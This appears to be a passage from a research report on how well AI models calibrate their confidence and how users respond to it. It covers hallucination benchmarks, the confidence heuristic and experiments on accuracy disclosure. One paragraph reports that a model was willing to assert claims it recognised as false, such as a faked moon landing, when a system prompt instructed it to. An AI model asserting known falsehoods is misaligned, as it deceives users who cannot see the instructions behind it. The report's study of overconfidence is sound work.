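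*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that some small models (3 to 9 billion parameters), when simply asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The ratio in the odds rule is therefore close to 1 for such a model, so its stated confidence should barely change anyone's mind.

### Whether models notice that they did badly

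People who overestimate themselves before a test often correct some of the error afterwards, because they remember which questions they struggled with. Cash and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do the same. People and four chatbots predicted how well they would do at tasks such as trivia, forecasting American football results and identifying sketches, then estimated how well they had done (Bittel, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University).

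People and chatbots were both overconfident beforehand, but only the people lowered their estimates afterwards. In Cash's illustration, someone who expects 18 right answers and gets 15 will typically estimate 16 afterwards. The chatbots, if anything, became more overconfident. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14.

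Cash and colleagues collected the data over two years, using successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and two Claude models, all much weaker than those of late 2026. The results on reasoning models suggest that newer systems may do better. Those results concern confidence in single answers, however, and don't show whether a model can recognize that it did badly over a whole session.

An early part of the same project also shows calibration without resolution. Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024), in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, report that ChatGPT's average confidence about football results matched its accuracy well, but its confidence was hardly any higher for the games it got right than for those it got wrong. People were no better at this, which may be because football results are hard to predict.

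### Declining to answer

A model's strongest possible hedge is to say it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models do this on factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right.

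In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, with 79% of its answers right. That implies it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The tiny LFM3-1.7B came next at 8%, which shows that a model can do well on this measure without knowing much.

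A user may care more about whether she can believe the answers she gets than about the net score. Excluding partial answers, Fable 5.2 was right on about 87% of the questions it answered. A hypothetical model that got only half the questions right and had a 4% hallucination rate would have a net score of only 48, but 96% of the answers it gave would be right.

Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models, led by Claude 4.1 Opus, scored slightly above zero. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger than the rise in scores, although much of it comes from models knowing more.

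Newer models don't always decline to answer more often. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 on the public questions from this test. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect, was about the same as Mythos 5's.

A refusal doesn't always mean the AI is unsure. On questions about exact words in books, most of the refusals that ffrench-Constant and colleagues recorded were about copyright.

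### Why training can make models sound too sure

Kalai and colleagues expect language models to be well calibrated after the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. The less probability a model gave to the text that actually came next, the larger its penalty, so a model that consistently gave some outcomes too much probability could reduce its penalty by giving them less. OpenAI's graphs for GPT-4, which they reprint, show that the model's internal probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

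Good calibration at this stage doesn't prevent false statements. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer that contained false claims.

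"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model in a test's instructions to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A guess that is 80% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should decline. If the guess is 95% likely to be right, the expected score is 0.5, so the model should answer.

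The argument explains guessing better than it explains an assured tone. A grader who checks only the final answer gives the same mark to "C" and to "C, but I'm not certain", so the test provides no reason to drop the hedge. Human ratings might provide one, because developers often train models towards the responses that people prefer. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer confident assurance, this training will teach models to report more confidence. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

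### Training towards better calibration

Later training does not inevitably make a model overconfident. Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with internal probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all of which had had such training. The stated figures were, if anything, slightly better calibrated. The reasoning models' good results also suggest that some training helps, but those models differ from the chat models in too many ways to tell which part of the training is responsible.

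Other researchers train for calibration directly by rewarding a model for stating confidence that matches its results. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), this is difficult when a model says "95%" almost every time, because reinforcement learning can reward only the figures the model produces, and few of them are lower. The paper's proposed remedy, CalibSFT, uses worked examples to change which figures the model tends to give before reinforcement learning starts.

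*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to teach a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to base its stated confidence on how consistent its answers were. The version planned in advance failed, and only a later modification worked.

It may also be possible to correct a model's stated confidence without retraining it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* describes a method that reads the model's internal signal of accuracy and adjusts the model's activity so that its stated confidence matches that signal. The method greatly reduced calibration error in every model tested.

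### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats calibration as part of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes this as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst, a confident wrong answer.

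Unlike that ranking, right-or-wrong grading treats the last three as equally bad. But the ranking doesn't specify how much worse a confident error is than no answer, so a model can't use it to determine how sure it should be before answering. The thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose would supply that number.

Models don't always follow such norms, either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it recognised as false, such as that the moon landing was faked, when a system prompt instructed it to and it judged the harm to be low. System prompts are instructions from whoever runs the service, and users often can't see them. When someone uses a model through another company's app, the app's maker may therefore have chosen the model's tone.

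## Whether confident delivery earns undeserved trust

A homeowner will probably believe a chatbot more if it answers "yes, definitely" than if it answers "I think so". Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for this habit of treating a more confident advisor as a more accurate one. The habit often serves people well with one another, and understanding why helps us see when it will fail with an AI.

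### Why confidence is usually worth listening to

Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, credit the idea to Thomas and McFadyen, who proposed it as a piece of game theory. Suppose two people want the same outcome but one knows more than the other. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that they can pool their knowledge efficiently if each sounds as sure as she is and the less sure one gives way. With a further claim about bluffing, which comes from later experiments, the argument runs like this:

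1. Advisors who know more are usually surer.
2. They sound about as sure as they are.
3. Listeners can tell how sure an advisor is.
4. Advisors who sound surer than they should lose credibility once their mistakes come out, so bluffing doesn't pay for long.
5. A listener will therefore usually do better by giving confident advice more weight.

Pulford and colleagues tested whether knowing more makes people more confident and whether their partners respond to that confidence. In the first experiment, 28 pairs of students looked at the same nine photographs and tried to identify a criminal. Each student also had a police-style composite picture that the other couldn't see. On the key trials, one student's picture closely resembled one of the photographs, while the other's didn't strongly resemble any. The partners talked for up to two minutes and then chose separately. Each earned 40p if both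 picked the culprit, 20p if both picked the same innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed.

Both students picked the culprit in 61% of these trials and agreed on someone else in 32%. In a pilot study without discussion, people with the poor picture picked the culprit only 7% of the time, so the students with poor pictures must have learned a lot from their partners. The better-informed students were also more confident (70 out of 100, compared with 57). In a second experiment, pairs did the easier task of comparing the sizes of simple shapes, and the better-informed student prevailed in 86% of trials. Results were similar in a third experiment whether students talked face to face or typed messages, so people don't seem to need a firm voice or a steady gaze to use the heuristic.

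These experiments don't separate the effect of confidence from that of other things well-informed people do. A student with a good likeness could describe the ears and eyebrows in detail. Better-informed students also tended to propose an answer first, and in the face task pairs settled on the first proposal about 2.5 times as often as they didn't. But some students clearly compared their confidence. When one put his at "near 75 to 80" per cent, his partner replied that this was much higher than hers and gave way.

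The theory applies only when both people want the same thing. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who promises that a car will last another five years. He may well know more than the customer, but his confidence shouldn't persuade her, because he would sound just as sure if the car were about to fall apart. The homeowner has the same reason to ignore how sure the plumber sounds when he calls £3,900 a bargain.

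### What people dislike about unsure advisors

The heuristic can also lead people to prefer the worse of two advisors. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked students to evaluate two fictional financial advisors, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. In the third, an advisor's confidence also affected how many correct calls students thought he had made. So people may use confidence in place of a missing track record, and it may also influence how they read one they can see.

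Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* that people don't simply dislike uncertainty. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events after receiving advice. They thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but not of advisors who gave a range or a probability, or who said only that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisors, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain.

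People therefore seem to rate advisors lower for doubting themselves, but not for describing an uncertain world. A chatbot that tells the homeowner "fair prices run from £3,600 to £4,600" shows her how rough its figure is, probably without losing much credibility. Saying "I'm not sure, but perhaps £4,200" gives her less information and may hurt its credibility more.

Not everyone favours the most confident advisor. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, but the difference disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain.

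### What happens to a bluffer

The best evidence that bluffing can backfire comes from studies of witnesses. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that a mistake damaged a witness's credibility more if she had been confident about it. After a mistake, a less confident witness could even seem more credible than a more confident one. In a follow-up study, *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) had people choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Whom they believed depended on how well each witness's confidence matched her accuracy, not on confidence or accuracy alone.

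Bayes' rule supports losing more trust in a confident advisor than in a tentative one after a mistake. Suppose a listener thinks an advisor who always sounds sure is equally likely to be an expert who is right 95% of the time or a bluffer who is right 60% of the time. She should give his first answer a 78% chance of being right. If it turns out to be wrong, the odds that he is a bluffer rise to 8 to 1, because bluffers are wrong 40% of the time and experts only 5%. The chance that his next answer is right falls to 64%. An advisor who had claimed only 60% confidence would have lost much less trust, because that claim already allowed for frequent mistakes.

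Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when listeners can't find out about an advisor's mistakes. In their second study, 377 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of five people from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each guess, they saw a fictional advisor's best guess, given as a ten-pound range, and could revise their own. They knew that the advisor had seen a full-body picture. Some advisors were very sure, averaging about 95% confidence, and others were unsure, averaging about 30%. At both confidence levels, half the advisors were right every time and half were wrong every time.

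One group learned after each photograph how far off the advisor had been, and another never did. The table shows the average weight each group gave the advice.

| | Very sure advisor | Unsure advisor | Advisor always right | Advisor always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Without feedback | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

With feedback, accuracy made a reliable difference to the weight and confidence didn't. Without feedback, it was the other way round. (The exact weights need some caution, because the formula ignored direction, so someone who moved away from the advice also counted as influenced by it.)

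It was reasonable for people without feedback to rely on confidence. They had no way to know that the researchers had assigned confidence independently of accuracy, and an advisor who claims 95% confidence deserves more weight than one who claims 30%, unless there is reason to think he is bluffing. The results show that an advisor who bluffs can persuade sensible people if they never see the answers.

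People who received feedback penalized overconfidence less than the witness studies might suggest. They rated advisors who were sure but wrong as the least credible, at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for unsure advisors who were equally wrong. They also gave less weight to advice from advisors who had been wrong, but whether those advisors had been sure made no reliable further difference to that weight.

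A third group could buy feedback with one of the lottery tickets they were earning towards a $100 prize. Only 35% of those with a very sure advisor ever bought any, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. People who bought none gave sure advisors a weight of 0.83 and unsure ones 0.42, while people who bought some gave both about 0.68. Because people chose whether to buy, the buyers may have differed from the rest in other ways. But sure and unsure advisors were assigned at random, so the difference in buying shows that confidence itself discourages checking, which makes a bluffing advisor harder to catch as well as more persuasive.

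### Where the argument fails for an AI

An overconfident advisor loses trust only if someone discovers its mistakes. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code can find the errors and trust the chatbot less, as the witness studies describe. But the homeowner who starts by giving a confident chatbot a 78% chance of being right about boiler prices will never get the feedback that would lower that figure.

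Confidence is a much better sign of knowledge in some models than in others, and a new user doesn't know which kind she has. People still respond to a machine's confidence. In the moving-dots experiment described earlier, participants gave extra weight to an artificial advisor that was merely more confident on average.

The remaining claims are that advisors sound as sure as they are and that listeners can tell how sure they are. Steyvers and colleagues tested both with language models. In the first of the two main experiments, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They did not see the model's internal probability for the answer.

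| | Resolution of the model's internal probability | Resolution of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so readers' estimates lacked most of the information about the models' reliability that the models' probabilities contained. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better on the multiple-choice questions.

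Readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This finding is less secure because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which gave them an unusually large share of hard questions. The models got only 50% to 63% right. Readers who expected a chatbot to do about as well as it usually does would have overestimated it on these questions even if they had read every explanation perfectly. The choice of questions is a less likely explanation for the low resolution, since a mix of easy and hard questions should have made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

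### Changing the wording

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording. The models' explanations included the words "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the models' internal probability. Readers gave clearly higher estimates at each step up in stated confidence. So people can recognize a chatbot's uncertainty when it is stated, and ordinary explanations fail to inform them because they largely leave it out.

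Steyvers and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the cases where readers saw "not sure" when the model's confidence was low, "somewhat sure" when it was middling or "sure" when it was high. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones than with ordinary explanations. But nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence, and people who did might learn to take its hedges more seriously.

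Matched wording improved people's estimates, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, where they responded after seeing the model's answer. Across both experiments, people went along with the model 82% of the time. When they departed from it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only a person who has a better alternative, such as a homeowner who can call a second plumber, and these people mostly didn't have one.

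In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Further analysis suggested that accuracy improved because people followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically reliable. Gaertig and Simmons found that people rate advisors lower for being "not sure", and in this study the same reaction was useful.

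### Confidence labels that match and labels that mislead

A label is a simpler way to show confidence than a hedge in a sentence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering each puzzle, participants saw an answer from what they took to be an AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the puzzles, or 50%. People in a pilot study were right on only about 26% without help, so the AI's advice was worth having.

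On eight puzzles, the confidence label was high when the answer was right and low when it was wrong. Fregosi and colleagues call this calibrated, though in this report's terms it is closer to perfect resolution. The label was reversed on seven puzzles and "medium" on the other five. Seeing the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted the answer and by 2 when it was reversed.

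The 18-point gap is a best case for confidence labels, since no real AI is sure exactly when it is right. Every participant saw both fitting and reversed labels from the same AI, so the comparison isn't between two systems. The two sets contained different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles.

In this experiment, when the labels were reversed, unwarranted doubt was at least as serious a problem as unwarranted confidence. Participants who started with a wrong answer rejected the right one far more often than they accepted it when it was labelled "low confidence", but accepted it more often than they rejected it when it was labelled "high confidence". Participants who started with the right answer were more likely to switch to a wrong one if it was labelled "high confidence", but even then more of them kept their answer than gave it up.

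### When the AI is worse than the person it advises

Displayed confidence can hurt people who do get feedback. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, asked 135 people to classify 192 distorted photographs into categories such as bear, bicycle and clock.

The blur is an invented example. The real options were 16 everyday animals and objects, and noise made some of the pictures very hard to recognise. Participants classified each picture alone, saw an AI's advice, answered again and then saw the correct answer. The AI was worse than people at the task for some participants, about as good for others and better for the rest. About half of the participants saw only the AI's top choice, while the rest saw its confidence in every option, shown as a shade of green.

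| AI's accuracy | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a right final answer | Effect on the odds of changing one's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About the same | No reliable effect | 41% higher |
| Better than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

If people would otherwise be right 80% of the time, these effects would lower their accuracy to about 75% with the worst AI and raise it to 82% with the best. The display probably made people less likely to accept the best AI's doubtful answers. But it made people using the worst AI change their own answers more often, even though they should have changed them less often.

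The worst AI was also the worst calibrated, so Tejeda Lemus and colleagues couldn't tell whether its low accuracy or its misleading confidence caused the harm. The display showed people alternative answers as well as confidence, and either might have prompted them to switch. Even so, the result should worry anyone who hopes feedback will correct a misleading display, because participants saw the correct answer 192 times.

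### Length, fluency and explanation

A long, smooth, well-argued answer can persuade people without expressing any confidence. Steyvers and colleagues varied length separately from stated confidence, comparing long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words) and bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is A". Readers judged answers with longer explanations more likely to be correct, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their resolution, a measure of that ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the difference was not reliable.

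Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, tested explanations of AI advice on people with some relevant expertise. At a large Chinese teaching hospital, 257 medical students each assessed 15 real clinical cases, giving probabilities for the possible diagnoses before and after seeing advice from GPT-4. The advice was right 73.4% of the time. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came with an explanation and whether it named a single diagnosis or gave probabilities.

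Explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. For an AI that is right 73.4% of the time, the net gain is about 1.9 points. Khanna and colleagues report 3.2, which is roughly the gain from the correct cases before subtracting the harm from the wrong ones. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would help overall with any AI that is right more than about 52% of the time.

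The students behaved as if the AI was 88% accurate when its explained advice was right and 79% accurate when that advice was wrong, so they gave even wrong advice more credit than the AI's average accuracy justified. Students who were unsure of the diagnosis beforehand gained 13.8 points from explained advice when it was right and lost 14.4 when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues stress how vulnerable this makes the unsure students. But if the AI was right as often on those students' cases as on the rest, they also gained the most overall, about 6 points.

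People's explanations can reveal more than an AI's about whether an answer is right. Khanna and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 study by Graeber, Roth and Schesch, in which explanations helped accurate information spread, mainly because people explained correct answers more richly. People who don't know the answer tend to say less or stumble. Khanna and colleagues suggest that AI explanations of right and wrong diagnoses differ much less in this way. If so, fluency that would suggest knowledge in a person just reflects how the system writes.

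An explanation can seem coherent without showing how the AI reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent it seems to a reader) from its faithfulness (how closely it reflects what the model computed). Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that once a model has committed to an answer, it produces the text that best fits that answer, so the explanation sounds assertive even if the answer was a guess.

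### Reading confidence into a machine

People sometimes perceive confidence that an AI hasn't expressed. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a striped pattern. After each choice, participants rated how confident the person or robot had seemed. Neither stated its confidence, and the same process generated the choices and response times of both.

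| Experiment | Confidence attributed to the machine | Confidence attributed to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with human-like behaviour | 54 | 46 |
| Robot with fast, machine-like behaviour | 64 | 52 |
| "Computer algorithm", no picture | 57 | 48 |
| Comparing countries' populations | 63 | 59 |

Participants also saw faster choices as more confident, and speed affected their ratings of the robot more than those of the person. Speed is a reasonable way to judge people's confidence, since they usually take longer when they are unsure. But a chatbot's speed may depend more on the size of the model or how busy the service is than on how confident it is.

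The difference between machine and person disappeared overall when the task was to recognise emotions in faces. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people attribute confidence to machines on tasks they expect machines to be good at. They tested this by showing participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then made the two equally accurate and stopped showing whether each choice was right. Participants rated the formerly better algorithm's confidence at 59 and the other's at 55.

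In this case, trust leads to perceived confidence, the reverse of the confidence heuristic, so a user could count the same belief twice. Suppose the homeowner thinks a chatbot is 80% likely to be right because she has heard that chatbots are accurate. If its plain "£4,200" sounds confident to her only because of that reputation, she has learned nothing new from how it sounds and should stay at 80%.

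In another of the experiments, participants made their own choices and could revise them after seeing advice. They changed their answer in about 30% of disagreements, more often when the advice came from the algorithm than from a person. Perceived confidence may have contributed, but participants also thought the algorithm was more competent, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of confidence and competence.

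### Whether hedging only moves the error

If hedges make people reject right answers as well as wrong ones, a chatbot that hedges more may replace over-reliance with under-reliance. Results from Fregosi and colleagues show that this is a real danger. How much it matters depends on whether the chatbot hedges on the answers it gets wrong, and on what the user does instead of relying on it.

Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 questions right and hedges on 32 of its answers. In one version, it hedges on 16 of its 20 wrong answers and 16 of its 80 right ones. In the other, it hedges at random, so about 26 of the 32 hedged answers are right. A user follows every answer that sounds sure and replaces every hedged one with an answer from another source, such as her own judgment or a second plumber. The table shows how many of the 100 questions she gets right.

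| What the user does | Her other source is right 70% of the time | Her other source is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every answer | 80 | 80 |
| Replaces hedged answers, hedges track errors | 86 | 77 |
| Replaces hedged answers, hedges fall at random | 77 | 67 |

Even when hedges are more common on wrong answers, she discards 16 right ones. She still gets more right overall if her other source is right on more than half of the hedged questions. If it isn't, she should follow the hedged answers too. Most people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues should have done the same. Random hedges don't help her decide which answers to trust, and neither does a standing notice that the AI can make mistakes, because it applies equally to every answer.

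Instead of rejecting a hedged numerical estimate, the homeowner can give it less weight. She can also treat a hedge as a reason to phone someone and check the answer before deciding whether to reject it.

The logic-puzzle experiment lends some support to Michael and colleagues' suggestion that training on people's preferences makes models sound too sure. On a four-point scale, participants rated advice as more useful when it was labelled sure (2.48) than unsure (1.87). Whether the label fitted the answer affected these ratings much less (2.21 compared with 2.09), although it greatly affected participants' accuracy.

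There is also a reasonable argument for exaggerating an AI's confidence. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that making an AI look more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions. This makes sense if people respond too weakly to advice. The online fact-checkers described earlier treated an AI's odds as if raised to the power 0.8, so they would read 80% as about 75%, and would need to see 85% to read it as 80%. But the radiologists in the same comparison had a power of 0.26 and would need to see 99.5%, while someone who takes the AI at its word should see 80%. No single exaggeration suits all these users, so the practice fails when the AI can't tell them apart. A user who discovers it also has good reason to discount the AI's later figures.

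## What users do when told an AI's past accuracy

Telling people how often an AI has been right could help them when its tone is a poor guide to its accuracy, but in experiments, accuracy figures have often changed people's decisions less than they should. In the 5-or-20 example, a judge who knew which type of advisor she had lowered her expected squared error from 68 to 50. A published figure could give her some of that benefit without her having to check any answers herself.

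### What each disclosure makes possible

Suppose an AI diagnoses faults in household appliances, and every fault has several possible causes. It gets 70 of 100 test questions right: 45 of the 50 about boilers and 25 of the 50 about washing machines. It also says whether it is sure of each answer. It gets 65 of the 75 questions right where it is sure, but only 5 of the 25 where it isn't. A user would get 60% right on her own, regardless of the appliance or how sure the AI is. The table shows how often she would be right if she always chose whichever answer, hers or the AI's, is more likely to be correct given what she knows.

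| What she knows | What she should do | Questions she gets right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can make mistakes | Guess which of them is better | 60 or 70 |
| The AI is right 70% of the time | Follow it if she thinks she is right less often than that | 60 or 70 |
| The AI is right 70% of the time and she is right 60% | Follow it every time | 70 |
| As above, and the AI is right on 90% of boilers and 50% of washing machines | Follow it only on boilers | 75 |
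| She is right 60% of the time, and the AI is right 87% of the time when sure and 20% when unsure | Follow it only when it is sure | 80 |

The AI is the same in every row. A single percentage helps a user only if she has a fair idea of her own accuracy, because a user who believes she is right 80% of the time will ignore an AI that is right 70% of the time. The order of the last two rows could also reverse with a different AI. With an AI whose confidence never varied, the final row would be no better than the third.

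### General warnings

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is true whether the AI is right 99% of the time or 60%, so it can't help a user work out how accurate hers is. At most, it could correct someone who thinks the AI is infallible or remind a busy person to check something important.

Every participant in the persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues had a similar notice, yet without feedback many still followed an assistant that had always been wrong. Since no group lacked the notice, we can't tell whether it reduced reliance at all, but any reduction was clearly too small.

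### One overall percentage

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach did some of the first work on stated accuracy in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). They used the speed-dating task that Lu and Yin later adopted, and told some participants how accurate the model was. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises the results. Participants who weren't told the model's accuracy agreed with it in about 75% of their final answers, and switched to its answer in 30% of initial disagreements. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% changed neither number. A stated accuracy of 90% or 95% increased reliance, but participants still agreed with the model only about 80% of the time.

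Someone who agrees with a 95%-accurate model on only 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions can get at most 85 right, 10 fewer than the model. Even if she overrules it on all five of its errors, she also overrules it on 15 questions it got right.

Yin and colleagues also showed participants, partway through, how accurate the model had been on the questions so far. After that, the stated figure no longer had an effect. Whether it was sensible to disregard the figure depends on where it came from. Suppose a model got 900 of 1,000 test questions right, and a user then sees it get 12 of 20 right. If she considers both sets equally relevant, she should lower her estimate only from 90% to about 89%. If she doubts that the test questions resemble hers, she should give far more weight to the 20 she saw, and people may well have such doubts about a number someone else reports.

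### When the figure is worse than people expect

A low accuracy figure can be more useful than a high one, because it can stop people from following a bad advisor. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show. In each episode, three contestants claim to be the same person, and two are lying. The 545 participants each read five transcripts and picked the contestant they believed. They then saw an AI's choice for each transcript and decided whether to submit it or keep their own. They earned $3 if their final answer on one randomly chosen transcript was right.

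The AI's choices came from GPT-4, which had identified the real person in 56% of 132 transcripts. Bhattacharya and colleagues grouped transcripts into sets of five so that the AI was right on one, two or three in each set. About half the participants learned this score before they decided whether to switch. The others knew only that an AI had read the same transcripts.

| AI's accuracy | Participants knew it? | Switched to the AI's answer | Own accuracy before | Final accuracy |
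|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 30% | 25% |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | 25% |
| 40% | No | 24% | 40% | 38% |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 42% | 44% |
| 60% | No | 25% | 37% | 48% |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 36% | 46% |

(The switching figures are shares of all transcripts, including those where the participant and the AI already agreed.)

Participants who didn't know the AI's score switched answers about equally often whether the AI was good or bad. As a result, they scored almost 5 points lower with the worst AI than they had alone. Those who knew the worst AI's score switched less often, and their scores didn't fall. Knowing the score also led to better final answers with the 40% AI. With the 60% AI, people gained about 10 points whether or not they knew its score.

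The evidence that disclosure prevented the loss is weaker than the evidence that it reduced switching. Both groups with the worst AI finished at about 25% accuracy. The informed group started lower, probably by chance, since nobody had heard of the AI at that point. The benefit appears only if we compare each group with its own starting accuracy.

People's expectations explain most of the pattern. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked participants who had not seen the AI's score how many of its five answers they thought were right. The typical reply was three, whatever the true number. A score of 60% therefore matched what people already believed, while 20% and 40% were worse than they expected. Participants gave these replies after deciding whether to switch, so they might have adjusted them to justify their choices. To check, the researchers asked new groups of about 30 people beforehand and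 paid them for accurate predictions. The typical reply was again three.

None of the AIs did better than people expected, so the experiment can't show whether learning that an AI is better than expected raises reliance as much as learning that it is worse lowers it. Yin and colleagues found that reliance rose when the model's stated accuracy was 90% or 95%, which suggests that good news has some effect. But a stated accuracy of 60% didn't lower reliance in their experiment, so expectations must differ between tasks or only partly explain how much people rely on an AI.

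Expectations also seem to affect whether people consult an AI at all. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which von Schenk and colleagues offered people a lie-detection algorithm without telling them it was right 67% of the time. Only a minority chose to use it, but those who did almost always followed it. People who thought more highly of the algorithm were more likely to use it.

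The game-show experiment differs from ordinary use in two ways. First, the score covered exactly the five transcripts in front of the participant, whereas a published figure always comes from other questions. Second, an AI that is right 20% of the time on a three-way choice is worse than a random guess, so its answer is evidence against the contestant it picks. If it picks the first contestant, the second and third each have a 40% chance on average of being the real one. But participants could only keep their own answer or submit the AI's, so anyone who had already agreed with the AI could not switch to a different contestant.

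### Why a percentage can change nothing

He and colleagues suspected that people use accuracy figures poorly because they don't grasp what the percentages mean in practice. They asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications, first alone and then after seeing a system's recommendation. Each right answer earned a 10p bonus. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the same figure compared with something more familiar: the five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against Covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

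| What participants saw | Share of final decisions that were right |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 54% |
| Recommendation and "75% accurate" | 55% |
| Recommendation, "75% accurate" and a comparison | 48% |

The system was right on seven of the ten applications. In a pilot study, 20 people without its help got only 43% right, partly because the researchers had included some difficult cases, so participants would have done much better by following every recommendation. Yet telling them the system's accuracy made no reliable difference to how often they agreed with it or switched to its answer, and it didn't improve their decisions. The experiment was large enough to detect a moderate effect, though it could have missed a small one.

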